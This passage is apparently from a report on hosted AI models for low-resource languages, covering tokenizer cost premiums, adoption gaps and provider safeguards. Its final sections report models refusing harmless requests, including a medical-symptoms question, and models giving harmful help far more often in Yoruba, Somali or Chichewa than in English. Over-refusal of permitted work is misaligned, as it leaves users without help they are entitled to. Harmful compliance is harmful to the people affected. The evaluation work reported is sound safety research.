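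A better test would train models that are identical except for their tokenizers. Lundin and colleagues cite experiments of this kind, mostly relevant to European languages, in which the tokenizer affected performance. So the tokenizer probably has some effect of its own. But the Wolof team still has to test a hosted model, because developers can't infer from a low token count that it knows a language.

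### Whether language holds back adoption

If models work badly in a language, its speakers may have less reason to use them. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, looked for this effect across 147 countries. They work at Microsoft and used its estimate of the share of working-age people in each country who use AI. They classed a country as low-resource if its dominant language had little text in a large web dataset.

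In 2025, about 9.9% of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Many low-resource-language countries are also poor, so researchers adjusted for income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and the age of the population. They also gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones. They estimated that 12.1% of people would use AI if language were not a disadvantage, instead of 10.0%. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 21% of actual use, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%.

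The result is plausible but fragile. After weighting, the comparison group carried about as much information as 21 countries. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of 1.7 to 2.3 points, and the intervals for two of them just included zero. The estimate for 2024 was smaller, at 14%, and not statistically significant.

Misra and colleagues' comparison of countries can't establish their conclusion that language independently drives the gap, even if the estimate is precise. Countries differ in ways the model leaves out, such as literacy, digital skills, the price of mobile data and how heavily companies promote their products. The study also doesn't measure how well AI works in each language, so it can't show that poor quality puts people off.

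The country labels are also a problem. Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal count as high-resource, apparently because of English and French, so speakers of Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof are wrongly grouped with speakers of high-resource languages. Iceland and Indonesia count as low-resource, although the paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. The researchers say that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects, which supports the direction of the result more than its size.

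Language can't explain most of the difference in ChatGPT use between rich and poor countries. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in a World Bank analysis, *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, that in May 2025 ChatGPT got nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones, and eight times as many as in lower-middle-income ones. Because these figures are per internet user, they don't just reflect how few people are online. But going online can be too expensive to do often. In low-income countries a five-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15% of an average person's budget, and in 2023 fewer than 5% of people there used basic digital services such as email. A model with perfect Chichewa would not change either figure, although a phone line or a village adviser can reach people who can't afford data or don't use digital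 services.

### Improvement without a say

For someone who wants a correct answer in Yoruba, the rapid improvement in Yoruba scores is a strong argument that renting a model works well enough without control over its quality. The best hosted models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2024, and customers got the improvement without collecting data or training anything. A community that had spent those two years building its own model might well have ended up with a worse one.

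Some of the improvement for speakers of low-resource languages was probably a by-product of providers' investment in other things. Lundin and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1, a related model trained to reason at length. The two models' English scores on AfriMMLU were almost the same, 88% and 90%, but the average for African languages rose from 54% with V3 to 67% with R1.

But gains that come this way can stop or reverse when the provider's priorities change. According to MultiLingual, GPT-5's reasoning version was marginally better than OpenAI's earlier o3 in Swahili and Yoruba but slightly worse in Arabic and French, and the faster version was slightly worse in every language tested. Speakers of Arabic and French are numerous and often well off, so a provider has a commercial reason to fix a decline in those languages. Yoruba at least appears in the published tables, so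 a bad score would embarrass the provider. A provider could let its model get worse at Kanuri without anyone outside northern Nigeria noticing.

Customers have some influence over the quality they get. Anthropic advises them to test the model in the languages they need, and a team with a few hundred good questions and some speakers willing to judge the answers can compare providers and pick the best. But comparing providers doesn't give a team working in Yoruba, for example, a way to get better Yoruba than the available models already produce.

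Communities and governments can also help improve hosted models by supplying data. Most African languages have fewer than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio, according to the World Bank. In Malawi, a data trust that the bank helped to set up signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies, and the supply of high-quality Chichewa audio grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at a preliminary cost of under $10 an hour. That is far cheaper than training a frontier model. A provider would still have to license the recordings and decide to train on them before callers to a service like Ulangizi heard any difference.

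## What speakers pay when billing is by the token

A provider's choice of tokenizer, which customers can't change, also affects what a service costs to run. Providers charge the same price per token in every language, but a message that takes 100 tokens in English can take over 200 in Yoruba and over 1,300 in Santali, a language of eastern India.

### How a tokenizer learns to split text

Developers build most current tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. They split a sample of text into single characters, which form the initial vocabulary. A program then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, joins the pair into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want, about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

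Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate the procedure with the string "she_shakes_shoes", where underscores stand for spaces. The string starts as 16 characters.

1. The letters "s" and "h" stand side by side three times, more often than any other pair, so the program joins them into "sh". The string now has 13 tokens.
2. The space and "sh" occur together twice and become "_sh", which leaves 11 tokens.
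3. The letters "e" and "s" also occur together twice and become "es", which leaves nine.

No pair now occurs more than once, so the program stops. "_shoes" now takes three tokens instead of six. Most of the text in a real sample is English, so the program mostly joins sequences that are common in English. Frequent English words become single tokens, while a Hausa or Yoruba word may stay in several pieces because its letter sequences were too rare to be joined.

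Languages with their own scripts start at a further disadvantage. Computers store text as bytes, and an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte while an Amharic or Odia letter takes three. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that most tokenizers now begin with the 256 possible bytes, because a starting vocabulary of characters from every script could exceed 130,000 entries. An English letter therefore starts as one token and an Amharic letter as three. The program needs two joins to turn those three tokens into one, and it makes them only if the letter is common enough in the sample.

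Diacritics cause a similar problem in Latin script. Yoruba marks tone with accents and puts a dot under some letters. The letter "e" takes one byte, but "ẹ́" takes five bytes, three for the dotted letter and two for the accent.

To test whether scarcity alone explains the difference between scripts, Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on parallel text, which has the same content in each language, so no script was scarcer than another. Token counts still differed at vocabulary sizes from 5,000 to 50,000, so part of the gap comes from the languages and scripts themselves. Even a language written in Latin letters can have a high count. Mizo, a language of north-east India, needs about 1.8 to 2.1 times as many tokens as English on all nine tokenizers measured by Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*.

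### One bill in two languages

Parallel text also makes it possible to compare prices. For a given tokenizer, the token premium of a language L is

P(L) = total tokens in L / total tokens in English,

with both totals taken over the same sentences. If the price per token is the same, this is also the ratio of the two bills.

At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an English exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost $0.0075. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba on GPT-4o's tokenizer, so the same exchange in Yoruba would take 2,370 input and 1,185 output tokens and cost about $0.018. A million such exchanges would cost $7,500 in English and about $17,800 in Yoruba. OpenAI lists similar prices for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10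 per million output tokens.

A service pays the full premium only if all its text is in Yoruba. In the farm-advice example, most of the 3,000 input tokens were a forecast and passages from manuals, which can stay in English. If the farmer's question accounts for 100 of those tokens, and only the question and the 400-token answer are in Yoruba, the request grows to 3,137 input and 948 output tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, a million questions would then cost about $790, which is 58% more than the $500 they cost in English. With all the text in Yoruba, the increase would be 137%. Services that translate everything into English first, like those Collis and colleagues describe, avoid the premium when the model works out its answer but may pay it when they translate.

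The premium also reduces how much text a model can process at once, because providers measure this limit, the context window, in tokens. Roy and colleagues estimate that a window of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Yoruba text as about 54,000 tokens would hold in English. In 2023, ChatGPT's window was 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues found that most of their Telugu and Amharic news-summary tests left no room for even one worked example, although such examples improved ChatGPT's results in most languages.

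Context windows are now much larger, up to a million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, so a farmer's question is very unlikely to fill one. But long documents and conversations can still become expensive sooner in languages that need more tokens. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) notes that Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer prompts. It simulates an assistant that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens at each turn and resends the whole conversation. Because French needs 1.41 times as many tokens as English in the simulation, a French conversation crosses the threshold at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, a French turn costs 2.8 times as much as an English one.

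Answers also take longer in languages that need more tokens, because a model writes one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, an answer that is 400 tokens long in English takes four seconds, and the same answer in Yoruba takes about nine and a half. Someone waiting on the phone would notice the difference, unless the service starts speaking before the answer is complete.

### Why the audits disagree about Yoruba

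Two studies established the problem in 2023. Ahia and colleagues compared 22 languages on ChatGPT and found that languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as English. When they ran actual tasks, they paid up to four times as much to summarise news in Telugu or Amharic. Speakers of the more expensive languages were often less able to afford the service. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others, according to Serval.

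OpenAI has since doubled the size of its tokenizer's vocabulary, and Arimbur and colleagues found that this cut Hindi's premium from 4.78 to 1.57. Several audits in 2026 therefore measured premiums again. Three of them tested Yoruba on the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and found premiums of 1.85, 2.37 and 3.14. A team planning a budget needs to know why these figures differ.

Somide's figure of 1.85 comes from testing 11 tokenizers on professionally translated FLORES-200+ sentences in 19 African languages. Roy and colleagues' 2.37 comes from testing three tokenizers on 120 short Python tutoring items in English and five other languages. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) got 3.14 by comparing seven tokenizers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages.

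Some of the difference comes from the texts. Roy and colleagues kept code and error names in English, as programming teachers do, which tends to lower the premium. For short technical phrases in Bengali, the premium was 1.65 overall but 2.11 when at least three-quarters of the letters were Bengali. Their Yoruba text was a machine translation that they checked only for obvious faults, and they call that result exploratory. They also averaged the premiums of individual items, so a short error message counted as much as a long explanation. The Declaration is a legal text, and its language differs from the way farmers talk.

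Somide's figure is lower partly because it compares tokens per word, not total tokens. The two measures are related as follows:

total-token premium = per-word premium × (words in L / words in English).

The two measures agree only if a translation has as many words as the original. Zulu expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so a Zulu text has fewer words and the per-word figure overstates its cost. For Hausa and Yoruba, the per-word figure seems to understate the cost. The table compares the two measures using the same OpenAI tokenizer but different texts.

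| Language | Per-word premium (Somide) | Total-token premium (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |

Hausa is the cheapest of the five languages by Somide's measure but costs more than Swahili and Zulu by Câmara's. The two used different texts, which may explain some of the disagreement. Amharic allows a closer comparison because Churchill and Skiena used sentences from an earlier version of Somide's collection. They compared whole sentences and got 5.91, while Somide got 7.36, which suggests that the Amharic translation has about a fifth fewer words than the English.

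Total tokens are the right measure for a bill. The premium was above two in both audits that compared Yoruba and English this way, so 1.85 is probably too low for planning.

Somide's dollar totals need even more caution. For a service with a million requests a month, Somide estimates annual bills of $182,669 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The estimates assume prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which the paper attributes to GPT-5. Those are GPT-4o's prices, and Arimbur and colleagues list GPT-5's input price as $1.25. The discrepancy makes little difference to the totals because output accounts for most of the cost.

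A more serious problem is that Somide assumes every user sends 1,000 words and gets 1,000 back. If a question has 50 words and its answer has 150, the English bill falls to about $24,000 a year. On GPT-6 Luna it would be about $1,200, and Amharic, at a premium of 5.91, would cost about $6,900 if Luna uses the same tokenizer. Amharic speakers would still pay almost six times as much, but few projects would fail because of a bill that size.

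Somide's broader finding doesn't depend on those assumptions. The African language had a premium above one in all 209 combinations of language and tokenizer. The lowest premium was 1.29, for Swahili on the open-weight model BLOOM. The highest on OpenAI's tokenizer was 8.92, for N'Ko, an alphabet used for the Manding languages of West Africa.

Speakers of widely spoken languages pay a premium too. Serval compares 1,997 English news sentences with 124 translations of them and finds that French takes 31% to 58% more tokens than English, depending on the tokenizer. The median translation takes 1.69 to 2.15 times as many. English isn't always the cheapest language, since Simplified Chinese takes 5% fewer tokens on the tokenizer of DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

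### How much depends on the provider

The premium for a language can be several times higher with one tokenizer than with another. Arimbur and colleagues measured 25 combinations of Indian language and script, using 2,009 parallel sentences. The table gives the total-token premium for four of these combinations. All the models except OpenAI's have open weights. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

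| Language | OpenAI, from GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 1.72 | 5.04 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 9.73 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 8.93 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 1.81 |

Sarvam's low figures show that high premiums for Odia and Santali can be avoided. But OpenAI's larger vocabulary did not lower Santali's premium, which rose from 12.76 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 13.72.

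Amharic speakers can save a great deal by switching models. Somide's per-word premium for Amharic is 7.36 with OpenAI's tokenizer, but 3.05 with Meta's Llama 4 and 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4, which are both open-weight models. The problem with counting words doesn't affect this comparison, because the Amharic text has the same number of words whichever tokenizer splits it. N'Ko users have less choice, since ten of the 11 tokenizers give premiums between 8.6 and 8.9, and the lowest premium, with Qwen 3's tokenizer, is still 5.96.

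Switching to an open-weight model can also raise the premium. In Roy and colleagues' tutoring text, Bengali's premium was 1.56 on OpenAI's tokenizer and 4.50 on Qwen2.5's. A Bengali school that moved from GPT-4o to its own copy of Qwen2.5 would stop paying by the token, but its computers would process nearly three times as many tokens. The school would therefore need more memory, and its pupils would wait longer for answers.

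A low price per token can therefore be misleading. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly bill for a support service with 100,000 chats, each with 800 input and 400 output tokens in English. The English service would cost about 6,800 rupees on DeepSeek's cheaper model, at its peak-hour price, and 9,400 on GPT-5 mini. In Hindi, however, the DeepSeek model would cost more than GPT-5 mini, at 19,100 rupees compared with 14,900. Sarvam 105B would cost less than either in both languages, at 3,600 rupees in English and 4,700 in Hindi, if its API uses the same tokenizer as the published model.

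Developers can check such differences before they commit. Câmara suggests that buyers count the tokens in the same text in their own language and in English. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer of its Claude models, but it offers a free token-counting service. Developers can use the counts to predict a bill, but outsiders can't see which Yoruba words the vocabulary contains or why a text is split the way it is.

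### When the price changes but the price list doesn't

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer but kept Opus 4.6's list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic said the same input would produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content.

Some outside counts were higher. Software developer Simon Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026) reports 1.46 times as many tokens in Anthropic's own instructions to the model. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* cites a community site where the average increase across 483 submissions was 37.4%. Anthropic said the new tokenizer improves how the model processes text, and reported that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently on an internal coding test.

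The increase varied by language. Willison (2026) counted the tokens in three versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, and the premiums in the table come from those counts.

| Version | Tokens before | Tokens after | Increase | Premium before | Premium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42× | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33× | 1.52 | 1.42 |
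| Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01× | 1.42 | 1.01 |

Mandarin's premium over English almost disappeared because the English text became 42% more expensive. The Mandarin text still cost 1% more than before. A language's premium can therefore fall without saving its speakers any money. Willison's token counts don't include any low-resource language.

A discount offset the change for some customers. Claude Sonnet 5, which also has the new tokenizer, launched at the same list price as Sonnet 4.6, with an introductory discount of a third that Anthropic made permanent in August. By Willison's counts, the English Declaration costs about 5% less to process at the discounted rate than on Sonnet 4.6, and the Mandarin version about 33% less. Without the discount, the English text would cost about 42% more and the Mandarin about 1% more.

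Comparisons between tokenizers can go wrong in the same way. Câmara reports that the vocabulary of Tucano, a Brazilian model, has a lower premium than six widely used tokenizers for 11 of 13 languages of the global South that use Latin script. For Guarani, an Indigenous language of South America, the premium is 1.61 on Tucano and 2.11 on OpenAI's tokenizer. But the developers built Tucano's vocabulary from Portuguese, so it splits English into too many tokens. Câmara calculates the premium by dividing by that English count, which makes Tucano's premiums look lower.

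Portuguese has a premium of 0.64 on Tucano and 1.15 on OpenAI's tokenizer. If both split Portuguese about equally well, Tucano needs about 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenAI's tokenizer for English, and would also need more for Guarani. The finding may therefore reflect how Tucano splits English more than how it splits Guarani.

### Paying in dollars

OpenAI and most of its rivals set their prices in US dollars, while a Nigerian service usually earns naira. Somide puts the exchange rate at about ₦900 to the dollar in January 2024 and ₦1,360 in June 2026. A $1,000 monthly bill therefore rose from ₦900,000 to ₦1.36 million, a 51% increase, with no change in use. At these rates, the naira lost about a third of its dollar value, not the roughly 70% that Somide reports.

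A company in Lagos that works in English also bears exchange-rate risk in proportion to its bill, but the Yoruba service is more exposed because its bill is larger. For the million exchanges priced earlier, the naira's fall would add about ₦3.5 million in English and ₦8.2 million in Yoruba. A team that kept the same model at the same dollar price would pay the full increase, but one that moved to cheaper models could easily have saved more than the naira's fall added.

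A provider that bills in local currency takes on the exchange-rate risk itself. Sarvam, for example, charges Indian customers 15 rupees per million input tokens and 60 rupees per million output tokens for its 105B model. It can still raise those prices, but customers' bills won't change with the exchange rate from month to month.

### What could narrow the gap

Falling prices have probably done more for Yoruba speakers than a perfectly fair tokenizer would have. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives GPT-5.6 Luna's old input price as $1.00 per million tokens. At a premium of 2.37, OpenAI's 80% price cut lowered the price of the Yoruba equivalent of a million English tokens from $2.37 to $0.47. Equal token counts at the old price would have lowered it only to $1.00. For a donor-funded farm line that wants to answer as many calls as possible, the price cut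 matters more than the ratio of Yoruba to English tokens.

But English-speaking customers got the same price cut, so the relative disadvantage remains. That disadvantage matters most to a business that has to cover its costs. The $500,000 system in the earlier example broke even at 1.25 million users, with running costs of 10 cents a user. If those running costs are all for tokens and the premium raises them to 23.7 cents, the system needs 1.9 million users to break even. Lower prices also don't enlarge the context window or speed up the answer.

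Changing provider can reduce the premium, and for Amharic the potential saving is large enough to justify testing other models. A team also needs to test the new model's answers, because a low token count doesn't guarantee good Amharic. Speakers of N'Ko or Santali have fewer models to choose from.

Speakers can also switch scripts. Many Indians already type Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English. Arimbur and colleagues found that switching to Latin letters cut the number of tokens by about half to three-quarters on GPT-4's tokenizer, depending on the language. The switch made little difference for most languages on GPT-4o's tokenizer and usually raised the count on Sarvam's. Somide suggests that developers consider Latin script for Bambara speakers who use both Latin and N'Ko, since the premium on OpenAI's tokenizer is 1.98 in Latin script and 8.92 in N'Ko. That would save money,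 but saving money on tokens is a poor reason for a community to give up its alphabet.

Fairer vocabularies would avoid that choice. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) describes one with the same number of entries as GPT-4o's. Each major Indian language has its own share of the training sample, and tokens can span several words, so "of the" can be a single token. This tokenizer needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for 161 of 204 languages, including 6% fewer for English and about a quarter as many for Odia. Nobody has yet trained a language model with it, so its effect on the quality of answers is unknown.

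Some languages needed more tokens in the same experiments. German needs 21% more than with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and Russian 15% more. When the researchers included more text in the 44 languages that still did worse than with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 33 languages overtook it but eight fell behind, and the Indian languages lost some of their gains. When the number of entries is fixed, improving a vocabulary for one language usually makes it worse for another. A vocabulary two and a half times as large beat GPT-4o's in 203 of the 204 languages, but a larger vocabulary requires more memory.

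A modest share of a tokenizer's training sample may be enough to help a language considerably. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share from zero to a quarter cut the premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further to three-quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. But commercial tokenizers have to cover many more languages, so they can't give each one a quarter of the sample.

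Repairing a finished model is harder. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and a new token needs an embedding that the model can already use. Churchill and Skiena tried to calculate suitable embeddings without retraining. They added single tokens for characters that previously took several, and tested the method on a small Llama model in 12 languages. The model's internal representation of a sentence was often similar before and after the change. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the answers stay as good. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

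Providers could charge by the character instead of the token, but Petrov and colleagues found, according to Serval, that this doesn't remove the disparity. Languages need different numbers of characters for the same content. Serval's French translation is 18% longer than the English, so French speakers would still pay more, though less than the 36% extra they pay with OpenAI's tokenizer.

Câmara proposes charging for a licence, for installed capacity or for each completed task. If everyone were quoted the same price per answered question, a Yoruba speaker would pay no more than an English speaker. But the provider and the customer would have to agree on what counts as an answer. Câmara has a commercial interest in the idea, as the founder of a company that plans to charge this way.

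A provider could also keep billing by the token and discount each language by its measured premium. Amharic speakers would then pay the English price for the same content. Ahia and colleagues regard the present system as overcharging, but processing more tokens takes more computing, so someone would have to pay for the discount. If the provider charged English-speaking customers more to cover it, those customers could move to a rival that didn't.

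## Safeguards designed by the provider

The provider also decides which requests its model should refuse. Those decisions matter to a Yoruba farm line whenever a caller asks how much of a pesticide is dangerous or what to give a sick goat. The safeguards can let through a harmful answer that they would have stopped in English, or block a harmless question because the model misread the Yoruba.

### Training, filters and usage rules

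A provider starts with safety training, in which it decides what counts as harmful and trains the model to reply accordingly. OpenAI used to train its models to answer or refuse based on whether they judged that the user meant harm. It trained GPT-5 to judge instead whether its answer would be safe, so the model can answer the safe part of a question. OpenAI found GPT-5 safer and more helpful than its older model o3. The safety gains were clearest on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, which include many questions about pesticides.

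Customers can't change the provider's rules, but their software can add its own instructions, known as a system prompt, to each request. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, suggests that these instructions make a large difference. Without any, the model gave harmful help with 5.3% of harmful requests over the API, compared with 0.5% when it had the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use. Still, a team that rents the model has to write such instructions itself. Anthropic ran the tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so the results don't show how well instructions work in Yoruba.

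Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 has filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Customers can choose whether a flagged request gets a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model that may also be weaker in Yoruba. Anthropic decides what the filters flag, and it reports how its cybersecurity filter performs by type of request, not by language. It loosens some filters for organisations it has vetted, such as life-science laboratories. Customers can also add their own filters, as Crop2Cash did.

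Finally, a usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, in any language, and the provider enforces it through customers' accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. All the callers to a farm line share the team's account, so a few suspicious questions could make the model refuse more requests from all of them, unless the provider can tell the callers apart.

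### Whether safeguards hold outside English

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a joint exercise that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, ran in early 2025. The exercise covered ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and people at the institutes reviewed the answers in their own languages.

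On average, reviewers accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm, so a Swahili team's choice of model could matter more than the gap between Swahili and English. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

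These results are reassuring about the two models, but they provide little evidence about today's hosted services, because both models are now old and the exercise tested them without a provider's filters. Most languages also had few reviewers and a single test run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's role in the network's exercises, found no exercises published after July 2025.

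Academic research also concentrates on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 144 safety datasets, of which 113 were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) summarises a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications, which found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Much of the concern dates from 2023, when GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of a set of harmful requests in low-resource languages, according to *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026).

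Providers' own results look much better, but mostly for large languages. In February 2026 Anthropic published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same seven languages it used for Fable 5.1. The model avoided giving harmful help on 99.1% of harmful requests in English, the lowest score, and at least 99.6% in each of the other languages. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic pooled the languages into a single score, which could hide a decline in one of them. OpenAI builds its main tests of prohibited content from difficult conversations with real users. This keeps the tests close to actual use, but a language with few users will contribute few conversations unless OpenAI deliberately adds some.

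*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent hosted models in African languages. It tested 16 models with 543 harmful requests in English, Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. Some requests came from an existing American-style test, and others concerned African settings. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and off-target replies, which neither helped nor refused. The table compares English with the average for the six African languages.

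| Model | Harmful answers: English / African languages | Refusals: English / African languages | Off-target replies: English / African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% / 9.3% | 90.7% / 83.1% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% / 7.5% | 80.7% / 79.9% | 8.4% / 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% / 32.6% | 81.0% / 43.4% | 5.0% / 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% / 2.4% | 76.0% / 53.6% | 21.9% / 44.0% |
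| Average of 16 models | 15.8% / 17.2% | 78.1% / 62.7% | 6.1% / 20.1% |

The average rate of harmful answers hardly changed. The models refused less often in African languages mainly because they misunderstood the request more often. The rates of harmful answers are higher than they would be in normal use, partly because the researchers had removed some of the requests that GPT-5.2 refused easily.

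Good safety scores in large languages can be misleading. In Anthropic's tests in seven large languages, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help with between 1.0% and 1.6% of harmful requests, depending on the language. On the 100 requests that Akinode and colleagues took from the existing test, its rate was 2% in English, but 11% in Swahili, 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yoruba. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 8% or below in all three African languages. The danger is therefore greatest with the small, cheap models that a farm line can best afford. Anthropic has since replaced Haiku 4.5, and newer models usually did better than older ones in the study, so the figure for Yoruba may have fallen, but tests in the seven large languages can't show whether it has.

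Small open-weight models do even worse at refusing. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four of them on 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all 100 in English but only seven in Somali. Of its other Somali replies, 12 gave harmful help and 81 were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a similar rate of harmful answers from the same model, with none for 75 requests in English and 35 for 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so a nonsensical reply could have counted as safe.

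### How thin data causes opposite failures

Too little training text can make a model both too lenient and too strict, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above 0.5. In English, harmful requests score 1 on average and harmless ones 0, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The model then misses under 1% of harmful requests and refuses under 1% of harmless ones.

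Now suppose the model was trained on much less Yoruba. Harmful requests score only 0.6 on average, because the model detects the danger less clearly, and the standard deviation of the scores doubles to 0.4. The model misses 40% of harmful requests and refuses 11% of harmless ones. If the provider lowered the cut-off to 0.3, the model would miss about 23% of harmful requests and refuse about 23% of harmless ones. Only a model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba would reduce both errors.

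*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity could still be used to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages, but the signal was weaker and the models refused less. When the researchers strengthened the signal in Qwen2.5-7B, refusals recovered. A provider could try the same repair without collecting more text, but its API customers couldn't try it at all.

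Other evidence suggests that models often don't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They could work out what a request was for in 99.2% of cases in English, but in only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other languages because they failed more often to produce a usable answer, not because they refused more often. When they understood a request, they were about as harmful as in English.

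Both explanations are probably right for some models and languages, and which one applies matters when a provider improves its model. If a model fails to understand Amharic, better training in Amharic could make it more harmful unless its safety training improves too. Akinode and colleagues found a small example of this with requests written for African settings. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, off-target replies in Amharic fell from 50% to 27%, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%.

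### Harmless questions that get no answer

In Anthropic's tests, over-refusal is rare. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in English, 1.06% in Hindi and 1.09% in Arabic. It was thus about three times as likely to refuse a harmless request in Hindi or Arabic as in English. Fable 5.1 refused no such requests over the API.

Those tests may be too easy. Anthropic also tried harmless requests with elaborate justifications or an academic framing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these, compared with 0.04% of harmless requests in English on the standard test. In one case it wouldn't tell a self-described medical student which symptoms suggest chemical exposure, though Opus 4.6 answered with a list that covered pesticides. A farm adviser could have the same question about a labourer who has just sprayed a field. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English,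 so it isn't known whether the rate would be higher in Hindi.

Akinode and colleagues report far more over-refusal, even in English, where GPT-5.2 refused 72% of their harmless requests and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46%. These rates are unlikely to reflect ordinary use, because the requests deliberately resembled harmful ones, such as asking how to get an edge in online exams, and GPT-4.1 may have mislabelled some replies. The comparison between languages is still useful because the requests were the same in each. Opus 4.8 refused slightly less often in the six African languages (42%) than in English, but its off-target replies rose from 16% to 28%. In Yoruba, off-target replies reached 39% and outnumbered refusals.

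A model can be too strict and too lenient in the same language. Aya 23, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, doesn't officially support Somali. It refused 34% of Dahir's 50 harmless Somali requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, and it gave helpful answers to 2% of the harmless requests. The other three models refused 0% to 12% of the harmless requests, and Gemma 2, the most helpful, answered 32% helpfully.

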